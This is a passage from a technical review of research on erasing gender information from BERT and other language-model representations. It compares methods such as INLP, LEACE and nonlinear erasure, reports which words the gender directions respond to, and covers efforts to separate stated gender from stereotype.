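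Both methods make the averages equal, but LEACE changes the vectors less. In this example, with equally large groups centred on zero, the average squared change is 2.1 for LEACE and 3.0 for mean projection. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear method, with or without an added constant, achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average change. On biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

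### One direction for the dataset or one for each profession

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes guardedness across a whole dataset from the stricter requirement of guardedness within each class of the main task, here each profession.

When Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied mean projection to the biographies, they computed a separate difference between women and men for each of the 28 professions, so they used 28 projections, compared with 300 for INLP. Profession accuracy was similar, at 75.2% with mean projection and 74.7% with INLP. But INLP reduced the gap in true positive rate between women and men by 64.3%, while mean projection reduced it by only 52.2%.

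Removing even 28 directions may leave a difference between women and men across the whole dataset. If female and male nurses have the same average representation, and so do female and male surgeons, the overall averages for women and men can still differ because more of the women are nurses.

The two conditions also have different consequences for fairness, because the TPR gap compares women and men in the same profession. With the original profession classifier, removing LEACE's single direction cut the root mean square of this gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. After Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, it rose to 0.158. Gender was still linearly guarded across the dataset, but a profession classifier could still treat female and male surgeons differently.

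### How much of the space 300 directions cover

On average, a random 300-dimensional subspace contains 39% of a BERT vector's squared length, while a single random direction contains 0.13%. Any effect of deleting a 300-dimensional gender subspace therefore needs to be compared with the effect of deleting a random subspace of the same size.

A uniformly random subspace can be too easy a comparison, because the vectors of real texts vary much more in some directions than in others. In their control experiments on GloVe, Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore drew random directions in proportion to how much the data varied along them. Removing such a direction removes about as much variation as removing a typical direction in the data, but the direction is chosen without reference to gender.

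### Principal components in each layer

Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) counted gender directions without training a series of classifiers. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, they adapted the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to BERT-base. A word's vector in BERT depends on its context, so they wrote two versions of the same text that differed only in 11 gendered pairs, including queen and king. They subtracted one version's vectors from the other's, position by position, and applied principal component analysis to the differences in each layer.

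To test a component, they projected gendered words such as "ballerina" and "barman" onto it and looked for a threshold that separated the female words from the male ones. They chose the threshold on 222 word pairs and tested it on 404 female and 595 male words. The first component separated the test words well in every layer, and the second did about as well in the middle layers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues keep one direction per layer, although this could mean that gender takes up two dimensions in the middle layers. They argue that the second component there encodes hardly anything new, because it resembles the first component of the initial embeddings, which BERT computes before its first layer.

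The argument isn't conclusive. Principal components of the same layer are at right angles, so the second can't be a copy of the first. But the initial gender direction may lie partly along both in the middle layers, in which case keeping only one would discard some of it. The test also uses isolated words with lexical gender, which are much simpler than biographies. Even if one component separates these words well enough to read gender from it, removing that component may not hide gender.

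### How many dimensions are enough to read a property

Reading a property from a model's representations can take a different number of dimensions than hiding it. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured how few dimensions are enough for reading. They trained a projection onto a small number of dimensions together with a small neural network that predicted the property from the projected representations, then looked for the smallest number of dimensions that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the best result.

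Hernandez and Andreas found that 4 to 10 dimensions in BERT were enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech, depending on the layer. Classifying the grammatical relation between two words took 5 or 6 dimensions, and finding which word another word depends on took 13 to 20. As a control, they assigned part-of-speech tags to words arbitrarily. Probes for these tags needed 26 to 256 dimensions and were less accurate, so the compactness comes from the linguistic properties rather than from BERT's vectors in general.

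They didn't test gender, but in the R-LACE experiments on biographies, a linear classifier predicted gender with 99.32% accuracy by reducing each biography to a single score. By this measure, gender takes up one dimension in the biographies.

After INLP removed the first classifier's direction, a new classifier found another with 98.98% accuracy. Gender information in BERT is therefore highly redundant, with many different directions each carrying nearly all of it. A direction carries some gender information whenever the average scores of women and men along it differ, which is true of every direction except those at right angles to the difference between the averages.

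One dimension of BERT's representations of the biographies is enough to read gender, and removing one suitably chosen direction hides it from linear classifiers across the dataset. Hiding it within every profession requires removing up to 28 directions. The 300 directions removed with INLP reflect the number of rounds its users chose to run.

### What linear methods leave behind

All of these counts are for linear classifiers. On GloVe vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a small neural network could still predict gender with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP, so the extra rounds did not help remove the nonlinear information. After R-LACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

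Even more gender information remains in BERT after erasure. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, applied several erasure methods to the biographies and then trained a network with two hidden layers to predict gender. They also measured compression, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar later did for each layer.

| Method applied to frozen BERT | Gender accuracy of the network | Compression | Profession accuracy |
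|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 30.81 | 79.89% |
| INLP | 95.77% | 7.76 | 75.65% |
| R-LACE | 98.55% | 13.31 | 79.77% |
| Kernelized erasure | 97.35% | 11.67 | 78.16% |
| Iskander and colleagues' method | 69.72% | 1.66 | 78.80% |

R-LACE stopped linear classifiers from detecting gender but lowered the neural network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The compression figures are more favourable to the linear methods, because they show that the network needed more examples to learn to detect gender after INLP and R-LACE, though it still could.

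Gender information can remain even when women and men have the same average. Suppose that each person is represented by two numbers, and that the first is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The second is 1 for women and −1 for men among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both have the average (0, 0), and a linear classifier trained on these numbers learns weights of zero. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to compute it.

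BERT's vectors would contain leftovers of this kind if BERT encoded gender somewhat differently in each profession. Women's and men's vectors can also have equal averages but differ in other ways, for example if women's are more spread out. A neural network's high accuracy doesn't show which of these patterns it has detected.

The nonlinear gender information in BERT largely duplicates what linear classifiers can read, so its presence doesn't mean that BERT encodes most gender information nonlinearly. Before any erasure, a linear classifier already predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, which left almost nothing for a nonlinear one to add. The nonlinear information becomes important only after erasure removes the linear part.

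### Testing the linear assumption with kernels

The R-LACE paper describes a "linear bias subspace hypothesis", that a linear subspace contains all the gender bias in a set of representations. Researchers can use kernel methods to test and relax this hypothesis. A kernel lets a linear method work as if each vector had many additional entries, such as the products of pairs of its numbers. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, one of these entries would separate women from men, so a linear method could find and remove it.

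Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended the R-LACE game to kernel spaces and looked for one direction to remove there. Iskander and colleagues point out that a classifier with a different kernel, or with the same kernel and different settings, could still recover gender afterwards. In their tests on GloVe, a nonlinear classifier identified gender correctly 96.2% of the time after kernelized erasure.

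Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that removing a direction in the kernel's space stops classifiers that are linear in that space, but a classifier that is nonlinear there may still detect gender. Removing a direction in BERT's own space has the same limitation.

The kernel results count against the strong form of the hypothesis, since gender information survives outside each linear subspace that these methods removed. They don't establish how many dimensions the nonlinear part has. The idea of a dimension is hard to apply to that part because the information may lie on a curved surface, or in combinations of numbers that individually carry no gender information.

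### Erasing nonlinear information

Iskander and colleagues kept INLP's repeated rounds but replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. In each round, they trained the network to predict gender, then moved every vector towards its decision boundary, where the network assigns both genders equal probability. The boundary can curve, so different vectors move in different directions. With a linear classifier, the procedure is identical to INLP. The neural version reduced the accuracy of a newly trained network on BERT to 69.72%, much lower than after any linear method but still well above the majority baseline.

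Newer methods get closer to that baseline, and their main difficulty is keeping profession information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to make the whole distribution of vectors, not only the average, the same for women and men. On Bias in Bios, their rank-200 version had a gender accuracy of 56.8% and a profession accuracy of 68.5%. The rank-50 version lowered gender accuracy to 54.0%, but profession accuracy fell to 54.2%.

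Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, passes the vectors through a series of small networks. Each network reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, while preserving other information. To check whether any gender information remained, they trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier to predict gender and reported the most accurate one. On frozen BERT's biographies, the best earlier method in their comparison left accuracy about 8 percentage points above chance, and Obliviator brought it close to chance. On fine-tuned BERT, the earlier methods left accuracy about 14 points above chance.

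Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lost much less profession accuracy than Obliviator when erasing gender. They train one network to turn each BERT vector into a code, and a second network to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's gender label. Because the second network is given the label, the code doesn't have to contain gender, and a penalty during training discourages the code from depending on it. On BERT vectors of biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% while gender accuracy was about 56%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% if it could use the profession labels during erasure.

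An accuracy of about 74% is only a few points below the roughly 79% that classifiers achieve on unaltered BERT vectors, so most of what BERT encodes about profession can survive without the information that the gender classifiers detect.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes gender completely if the second network rebuilds every vector perfectly and the code is fully independent of gender. Training on real data doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is false for the biographies because women and men differ in their professions. Erasing gender perfectly would therefore also require discarding some information about profession.

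The amount of other information Obliviator must discard to erase gender seems to depend on the model. When Akbari and colleagues gave it the profession labels, it erased gender from the vectors of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger and newer model, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the loss reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, which may not exist in the real world.

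Even if a few classifiers fail to detect gender, another might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Their extreme case is a vector that contains the gender label in encrypted form, which a classifier without the key could predict no better than chance.

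## Which words and topics does the gender subspace respond to?

The first gender direction that INLP finds in biographies responds mainly to pronouns. Later directions respond to first names, to topics such as midwifery and preschool, and to many words with no obvious connection to gender. The most detailed evidence is in the appendix of the original INLP paper, where Ravfogel and colleagues list the words closest to individual directions. The lists use FastText word vectors, not BERT.

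### Words closest to each direction

A biography's FastText vector is the sum of its words' fixed vectors, so a direction's score for the biography is the sum of its scores for the words:

w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · vₙ

Each word adds the same amount to the score wherever it appears, so scoring single words is enough to find out what a direction responds to. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 20,000 most common words and ranked them by cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors) to each of the first 15 of their 150 directions. These are some of the closest words:

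| Direction | Towards men | Towards women |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | his, he, himself | herself, she, her |
| 2nd | himself, him, Gavin | Hatha, midwifery, feminist |
| 3rd | Mark, Jon, Darren | Actress, Zumba, Diana |
| 4th | Gordon, he, wind | hers, recipe, cookbooks |
| 5th | 1935, 1955, namely | Roots, FHM, yoga |
| 8th | Papers, Categories, wherein | Botox, LASIK, periodontal |
| 10th | 82, 92, 91 | ASP.NET, committer, Seth |
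| 11th | Cisco, Philips, Sharp | preschool, caregivers, homeowners |
| 14th | comparison, Hart, refereed | Matthew, couples, LGBTQ |

Pronouns are still near the top of the lists for the second and fourth directions, so removing the first direction doesn't remove all the pronoun information. In later directions, the words on the women's side are usually easier to interpret than those on the men's side. Years might appear on the men's side because men make up a larger share of older people with biographies online, but that is a guess. Ravfogel and colleagues say it is unclear whether such words are noise or reflect subtle differences in how people write about women and men.

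"Seth" and "Matthew" are on the women's side, which suggests that not every direction has a meaning of its own. A later classifier only has to separate the vectors that remain after the earlier projections. The earlier directions have already accounted for most of the gender information in a man's name, so a later classifier can shift the name slightly towards women if that helps to separate those vectors.

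The topics may also depend on which profession the researchers randomly drew for each round. "Botox", "LASIK" and "periodontal" would make sense if the eighth round used a medical profession, and "ASP.NET" and "committer" would make sense if the tenth used software engineers. If so, a different random order could produce different lists.

A high cosine similarity also doesn't mean a word has much influence on the classifier. "Hatha", a style of yoga, may lie close to the second direction, but it can only affect the few biographies that contain it, while "she" affects a large share of all the biographies.

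Ravfogel and colleagues did a related analysis with a bag-of-words representation, in which each word of the vocabulary has its own entry. They compared the weights of a profession classifier before and after 100 rounds of INLP. The weights for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but those for "specializes", "English", "practices", "Spanish" and the comma were also among the most changed. On average, the weights of words the researchers considered gendered changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the whole vocabulary.

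### Words with the highest gender share

The 15 lists cover only a tenth of the FastText gender subspace. To summarise the whole subspace, Ravfogel and colleagues ranked words by gender share and printed the top 200. "Motherhood" ranks first, and the list also includes "preschool", "breastfeeding", "feminism", "masculinities" and "women". Other words reflect stereotypes or fields of work, including "teacher", "fashion", "semiconductors" and "STEM".

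Many of the rest are harder to explain. The list has many Indian first names, both women's (Neha, Shweta, Pooja) and men's (Sunil, Rajesh, Manoj). Names of both genders can rank highly because the gender share has no sign. But the list also includes Indian cities such as Pune, Kanpur and Hyderabad, which don't indicate anyone's gender. The subspace may contain a component for India, perhaps because the ratio of women to men in some professions differed in biographies that mention the country. Technical terms and institutions, such as "WebSphere", "J2EE", "photovoltaic", "NVIDIA", "UNESCO" and "MIT", are also common. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations may explain words like "trauma", "smile", "forgiveness" and "920".

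"She", "he", "her" and "his" dominate the first direction but are not among the 200 words, because all 150 directions count equally toward the gender share, whether they separate women from men almost perfectly or barely at all. A pronoun can have a large component along the first direction and still have much of its length outside the subspace, so a word like "photovoltaic" can get a higher share from small components along many directions.

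A word's gender share also depends on the size of the subspace. If the vectors had FastText's usual 300 dimensions, 150 directions would cover half of them, and a vector pointing in a random direction would have a gender share of about 0.71. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a word signals gender. Repeating INLP with shuffled gender labels would be a useful control, since any word that still ranked highly would do so for reasons other than gender.

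### Finding the words that matter in BERT

There seems to be no published word list of this kind for BERT's INLP subspace. The FastText method doesn't transfer directly, because BERT's CLS vector is not a sum of fixed word vectors. "Nurse" can raise the gender score of one biography and lower another's, depending on the surrounding words. Researchers could feed BERT single words and measure their gender shares, but the subspace was fitted to whole biographies, so the results might not be meaningful.

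The closest equivalent is the principal component analysis by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who tested a gender direction from each BERT layer on words like "ballerina" and "barman". *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a similar check for first names in newer language models. It compares a classifier that predicts gender from a name's full vector with one that uses only the vector's projection on a single gender direction. If the two are about equally accurate, the direction has kept the gender information. Both tests use words whose gender is known in advance, so they can't uncover unexpected topics.

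Researchers can find words that unexpectedly signal gender by testing them in context. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two relatives of BERT (DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and the larger Llama 2 to predict the gender of applicants to a US medical residency programme. They first replaced names with placeholders and changed words such as "he", "Mr" and "father" to their female counterparts. They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by comparing the model's output with and without that word, averaged over many combinations of the other words. The words that pointed to women included "emotional" and "humanitarian".

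The models predicted gender with up to 68% accuracy, but men were the subject of 69% of the 8,992 letters, so always guessing "man" would have been slightly more accurate. Alexander and colleagues therefore put more weight on a score that counts women and men equally, and they conclude that the models did better than chance. Removing the most predictive words and retraining lowered accuracy by at most 5.5%, so no short list of words accounted for everything the models had used.

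### Turning altered vectors back into text

Another way to study a gender representation is to change it and see what text the new vector corresponds to. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) did this with biographies from Bias in Bios in *Intervention Lens*, later retitled *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*. They used GTR-base, a text retrieval model, as the encoder and did not use INLP, so their results are indirect evidence about BERT's gender subspace.

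GTR-base first turns a biography into a vector by averaging its token vectors. The researchers then alter the gender information in that vector. Finally, an inversion model generates a draft text to match the altered vector. It encodes the draft, compares the result with the altered vector and revises the text, repeating these steps up to 20 times.

Avitan and colleagues compared three ways of altering the gender information in vectors. LEACE makes the average vectors of women and men equal. MiMiC moves the vectors of one gender so that they have the same average and spread as those of the other. For example, in one dimension, a man whose score is one standard deviation above the men's average ends up one standard deviation above the women's average. MiMiC+ then pushes the vector further in the same direction.

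One of the original biographies says that a Florida lawyer, "Barry Wax was selected to Super Lawyers for 2017 - 2018" and that he is allowed to practise before the state's courts. After MiMiC changed the vector from male to female, the decoded text began "In 2016, Ms. Wax was selected by her peers". It also listed practice areas that the original didn't mention, including employment, bankruptcy and family law. The MiMiC+ version focused on family law and added child custody. The text decoded after LEACE kept the name Barry Wax and referred to "his practice".

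Some of these changes have nothing to do with gender. The inversion model often alters dates and places or paraphrases a text even when nobody has changed the vector. To allow for this, Avitan and colleagues compared the altered texts with texts decoded from unaltered vectors. They used about 14,500 biographies and ranked words by the ratio of their frequencies in the two sets. These are some of the words that changed most:

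| Change to the vector | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Male to female, MiMiC | ms, jennifer, happy, domestic, maternal | himself, prof, edward, enterprise, hardware |
| Female to male, MiMiC | mr, robert, developer, managers | mrs, nicole, caring, classrooms, lingerie |
| Men's biographies, LEACE | ms, colleagues, grace, happy, teach | elite, theater, mentor, hollywood |
| Women's biographies, LEACE | him, mr, authority, adventure | compassion, babies, classrooms, humanitarian |

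Pronouns, titles and first names changed, as expected, but so did words for care, teaching and technology. "Humanitarian" became less frequent when LEACE removed gender from women's biographies, and it was also a cue for women in the recommendation letters, a different kind of text studied with a different model.

The full lists also contain "kau", "0560" and long strings of digits. Such chance entries are likely because the ranking includes any word that appeared at least five times. A rare word that disappears can rank above a common one whose frequency changes by half.

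Individual examples show how closely gender and profession are connected in these vectors. Avitan and colleagues noticed that the title "Dr." often became "Ms." when they changed a doctor's biography from male to female. In one case, the American Board of Pediatrics, which certifies doctors, became an "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". In another, a nurse's biography kept "she" and "her" after MiMiC changed its vector from female to male.

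Five human raters judged the gender of the person described in 100 texts for each type of change. After MiMiC, they read 82% of the originally female biographies as male, up from 3% before the change, and 86% of the originally male biographies as female, up from 10%.

Text reconstructed after LEACE was still mostly gendered. Raters read 66% of the originally female biographies as male, 26% as female and 8% as unclear. The inversion model was trained on biographies, which nearly always contain a gendered pronoun, so it probably generated one anyway. Even when linear classifiers can't predict gender from a vector, the corresponding text may still be gendered.

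The inversion model adds changes of its own. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by using GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, which generate text themselves. Such a model can choose each word by adding random noise to the score of every possible next word and picking the word with the highest total. The researchers inferred noise values that would have produced an existing text, altered the model and ran it again with the same noise, so any difference between the two texts comes from the alteration. Changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated parts of the text, so the side effects in the biographies are probably not all due to poor decoding.

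Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, split each vector into a gender part and a remainder. They replace the gender part with the value they would expect for a text of the other gender with the same remainder, then give the altered vector directly to a classifier. For example, suppose that t measures how much a text is about nursing, and that the gender part is usually 1 + t/2 for women and −1 + t/2 for men. A woman's text with t = 4 has a gender part of 3, which the method changes to −1 + 4/2 = 1 rather than reversing its sign to get −3. The replacement value has to depend on the remainder because the gender part is correlated with the text's other content.

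### The correlated-features objection

This correlation underlies the main objection to interpreting the subspace as "gender". A gender classifier's direction can include profession, as the example of the four nurses and surgeons illustrated. Kumar and colleagues propose a causal standard instead: a feature belongs to gender only if changing the person's gender, and rewriting the text accordingly, would change the feature. The word "she" meets this standard, but "midwifery" doesn't if the person would have been a midwife either way.

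A larger example shows how this affects the gender share of a word. Suppose that half of the people in a dataset are women, that 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, and that two numbers represent each biography:

- The first is a gender cue. It averages 1 for women and −1 for men, and it varies around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8.
- The second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons.

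A least-squares classifier trained to predict gender gives the first number a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.3. Scaled to length 1, these weights give the direction (0.86, 0.51). A word such as "ward", with the vector (0, 1), carries information about profession and none about gender. Its gender share would still be 0.51, so it would look gendered.

Using profession makes the classifier more accurate overall. It identifies gender correctly for 92% of the people, compared with 89% for a classifier that uses the gender cue alone. But its accuracy on male nurses falls from 89% to 69%, and likewise for female surgeons. Kumar and colleagues turn this drop into a spuriousness score:

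spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on the exceptions) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the exceptions)|

The exceptions are people who go against the correlation, here male nurses and female surgeons. A clean classifier is trained on a single profession, so it can't use profession as a cue. The score in the example is |1 − 0.69/0.89|, or about 0.22, and a classifier that ignored profession would score 0.

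The weight on profession grows as the gender cue becomes less reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the profession weight is 4% of the gender weight. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 3.75 times the gender weight. This could explain why the FastText lists start with pronouns and move on to topics. The first classifiers can use very reliable cues, but INLP then removes those, which leaves later classifiers with weaker cues and correlated topics.

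Kumar and colleagues tested the objection on RoBERTa with classifiers that couldn't have learned to use the unwanted attribute, because it had the same value in all their training examples. INLP should therefore not have harmed these classifiers. In one task, the classifier had to recognise when two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried between contradiction and negation words, except zero. In another task, the classifier had to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the unwanted attribute was the author's gender. Its accuracy fell below 60% when mentions and gender were correlated.

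These experiments are strong evidence that INLP removes more than the named attribute, but they kept the task classifier fixed while INLP changed its input, so retraining the classifier may repair some of the damage. When Ravfogel and colleagues retrained a profession classifier after 300 rounds of INLP on BERT, its accuracy was 75.2%, down from 80.9% before INLP.

### Balanced data and training within professions

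The simplest remedy is to balance the data. If half of the nurses and half of the surgeons in the example are women, the classifier's weight on profession and the gender share of "ward" both fall to zero. Results on the uncorrelated dataset in Kumar and colleagues' negation experiment are evidence that this can work.

Researchers can only balance attributes that are labelled, and the biographies have labels for profession but not for medical speciality, nationality or age. Balancing also doesn't prevent the damage from running INLP for too many rounds. On artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the unwanted attribute was sentence length, INLP eventually destroyed the task information even when number words and sentence length were uncorrelated.

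Training each classifier within one profession has a similar effect without discarding data. The FastText lists test this remedy, because Ravfogel and colleagues had already trained those classifiers within professions. The fact that most nurses are women therefore can't alone explain why "midwifery" is listed. Within some profession, women's biographies probably mention midwifery more often than men's do. "Preschool" could separate female from male teachers in the same way.

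Whether such topics within a profession are contamination depends on the purpose. Someone trying to find where a model stores a person's stated gender would exclude midwifery, but someone trying to stop a hiring tool from inferring gender would include it, because the tool could use it as a proxy.

### Erasure methods that protect profession

Because gender and profession overlap, removing gender can also remove information about profession. Newer methods are designed to limit this loss. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE, which later work calls SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it makes the average vectors of women and men equal, but it also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the profession label. For two professions, this means keeping the difference between their average vectors. Among the linear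 methods that meet both conditions, it changes the vectors least.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to recognise professors. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data, then measured accuracy on test data with no such correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, overall and on the group with the lowest accuracy.

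However, SPLICE does not separate gender from profession. It removes the same direction as LEACE, the difference between the women's and men's averages, which partly reflects profession. Holstege and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLICE can only help when the classifier stays fixed or has such a penalty.

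*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that no method can avoid a trade-off here. When women and men have the same average vector within each of two professions, the difference that remains between all women and all men is

(share of nurses among women − share of nurses among men) × (nurses' average − surgeons' average)

This is zero only if the two shares are equal or the two professions have the same average. So when gender and profession are correlated, a method can equalise women and men across the dataset or within each profession, but it can do both only if it also makes the professions linearly indistinguishable.

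The paper proposes TC-LEACE, which equalises women and men within each profession and lets the overall averages differ. Applying all three methods to the example gives these average values for the profession number:

| Group | Original | LEACE | SPLICE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.18 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | −0.29 | −0.63 | −1 |
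| Female surgeons | −1 | −1.18 | −2.50 | −1 |

LEACE cuts the average difference between nurses and surgeons from 2 to 0.94, and SPLICE restores it to 2. But under both methods, male nurses score four times as high as female nurses, because there are fewer men among the nurses and the overall averages for women and men must match. TC-LEACE leaves no difference between men and women within either profession, but anyone who can recognise a nurse can still guess "woman" and be right 80% of the time.

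TC-LEACE needs profession and gender labels for the same people when it is fitted, but not afterwards. The experiments in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used chest X-rays and photographs of faces. On the X-rays, the method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE. Its performance on BERT's biographies, with 28 professions instead of two, is still unknown.

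## Can stated gender be separated from stereotype?

In "She is a plumber", the pronoun marks the person as a woman, while the profession is stereotypically male. A model that continues this text should keep using "she" for her, but it shouldn't default to "he" for the next plumber. If the model encoded stated gender and stereotype in different directions, researchers could remove the stereotype and keep the effect of the pronoun. Researchers who apply INLP to biographies don't attempt this separation, and the gender subspace they find mixes the two.

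### A probe for each kind of gender

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to separate what they call factual gender from gender bias. Factual gender comes from pronouns and words like "queen", and gender bias is the association of a neutral word like "nurse" with one gender. They studied BERT-base, BERT-large and a related model, ELECTRA.

To measure the bias of a noun, they hid the pronoun in a short sentence and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "he" and "she":

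effect of a noun = log(P(he) / P(she)) with the noun visible − log(P(he) / P(she)) with the noun hidden

The subtraction removes any preference that comes from the rest of the sentence. In BERT-base, "nurse" had an effect of −2.85, slightly stronger than the −2.75 of "queen", although a queen is female by definition and a nurse is not. If the logarithms are natural, "nurse" divides the odds of "he" against "she" by about 17.

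Limisiewicz and Mareček then looked for these effects in the vectors, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring." For bias, they hid the pronoun and took the model's vector at that position twice, once with "nurse" visible and once with it hidden. The difference between the two vectors is what the noun contributed. For factual gender, they hid the noun and compared the vectors at its position with the pronoun visible and with the pronoun hidden.

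Their probe rotates each difference vector, which changes the axes but not the vector's length, and then multiplies every coordinate by a trained number. Leaving out a constant shift, its prediction is the length of the result:

prediction = ‖s ⊙ O(h − h₀)‖

Here h and h₀ are the two vectors, O is the rotation, s contains the multipliers (768 for BERT-base), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An ordinary length can't be negative, so the probe takes the length of the positive entries minus the length of the negative ones. For bias, training adjusts O and s until the prediction matches the measured effect of the noun. For factual gender, the target is −1 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they". The two tasks share one rotation but have separate multipliers. Most multipliers tend to end up near zero, and the others mark the dimensions a task needs.

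In the last layer, the predictions for factual gender correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.95. For bias, the correlation was 0.88 in BERT-base, 0.95 in BERT-large and only 0.45 in ELECTRA. The bias probe needed between 18 and 80 dimensions, depending on the model, and shared some of them with the probe for factual gender.

A weakness of the design is that one probe reads the positions of hidden pronouns and the other reads those of hidden nouns. Some of the separation between their dimensions could therefore come from BERT encoding expected pronouns and expected nouns differently, rather than from two kinds of gender.

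### Filtering out the bias dimensions

Limisiewicz and Mareček then set the bias dimensions to a constant in the model's last layers and rotated the vectors back. A second version of the filter spared any dimension that mattered more for factual gender than for bias. They tested both on 104 neutral nouns, mostly professions, and on 26 gendered nouns such as "king" and "waitress". A good filter would bring the effects of the neutral nouns close to zero and leave those of the gendered nouns large. These are the results of filtering the last two layers:

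| Model and filter | Mean squared effect, neutral nouns | Mean squared effect, gendered nouns | Hidden words guessed | Hidden pronouns guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 0.504 | 6.177 | 52.6% | 73.2% |
| BERT-base, bias | 0.102 | 2.213 | 47.4% | 59.7% |
| BERT-base, bias but not factual gender | 0.145 | 2.965 | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| BERT-large, none | 0.099 | 1.363 | 51.6% | 79.9% |
| BERT-large, bias | 0.015 | 0.267 | 50.4% | 77.4% |
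| BERT-large, bias but not factual gender | 0.020 | 0.755 | 51.0% | 78.5% |

The separation worked fairly well in BERT-large. The second filter kept only 20% of the squared effect for neutral nouns but 55% for gendered nouns, and it only slightly reduced accuracy at guessing hidden words.

It worked less well in BERT-base, where the plain filter left 20% of the effect for neutral nouns and 36% for gendered nouns, and the second filter left 29% and 48%. Sparing the factual dimensions mostly weakened the filter for both kinds of noun. Even after the plain filter, BERT-base was slightly more biased by this measure than unfiltered BERT-large.

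The last column comes from paragraphs in which a person's name usually reveals the gender of the hidden pronoun, so a model can predict the pronoun without relying on a stereotype. In BERT-base, the plain filter lowered accuracy on men's pronouns from 75.2% to 70.6%, but on women's pronouns from 71.2% to 48.7%. The dimensions labelled as bias evidently also encoded a good deal of stated gender, especially for women. BERT-large did better. When Limisiewicz and Mareček applied the second filter to its last four layers, it predicted 80.1% of the pronouns correctly, about the same as before.

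Even a perfect filter would leave a person's stated gender in the vectors. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore warn against using the filter for tasks like predicting professions from biographies, where a new classifier could learn to use the stated gender.

### How far the two overlap

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, returned to the problem with Meta's larger and newer Llama models. They prove that LEACE can erase stereotype without affecting factual gender if two conditions hold. The subspaces through which the vectors correlate with stereotype and with factual gender must be at right angles, and the two signals must be independent once the vector is known. They think the independence condition is unlikely to hold in a real model, so their method uses a threshold. It erases a dimension related to stereotype unless that dimension is far more strongly related to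 factual gender.

In Llama 2 13B, the signal for factual gender was strong and concentrated in a few dimensions, while the signal for stereotype was weak and spread over many. In the twelve edited layers, the method erased 304 to 782 dimensions per layer and spared 12 to 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

The model's predictions changed in a similar way. Limisiewicz and colleagues estimated how strongly its choice between "he" and "she" depended on human ratings of each word's stereotype and factual gender. With the exemption, the coefficient for stereotype fell from 0.244 to 0.119 and that for factual gender from 0.322 to 0.206. Erasing without the exemption reduced them to 0.098 and 0.159. The exemption helps, but stated gender and stereotype overlap too much in this model for a linear edit of this kind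 to remove nearly all of one and leave the other intact.

### A Dutch BERT trained from scratch

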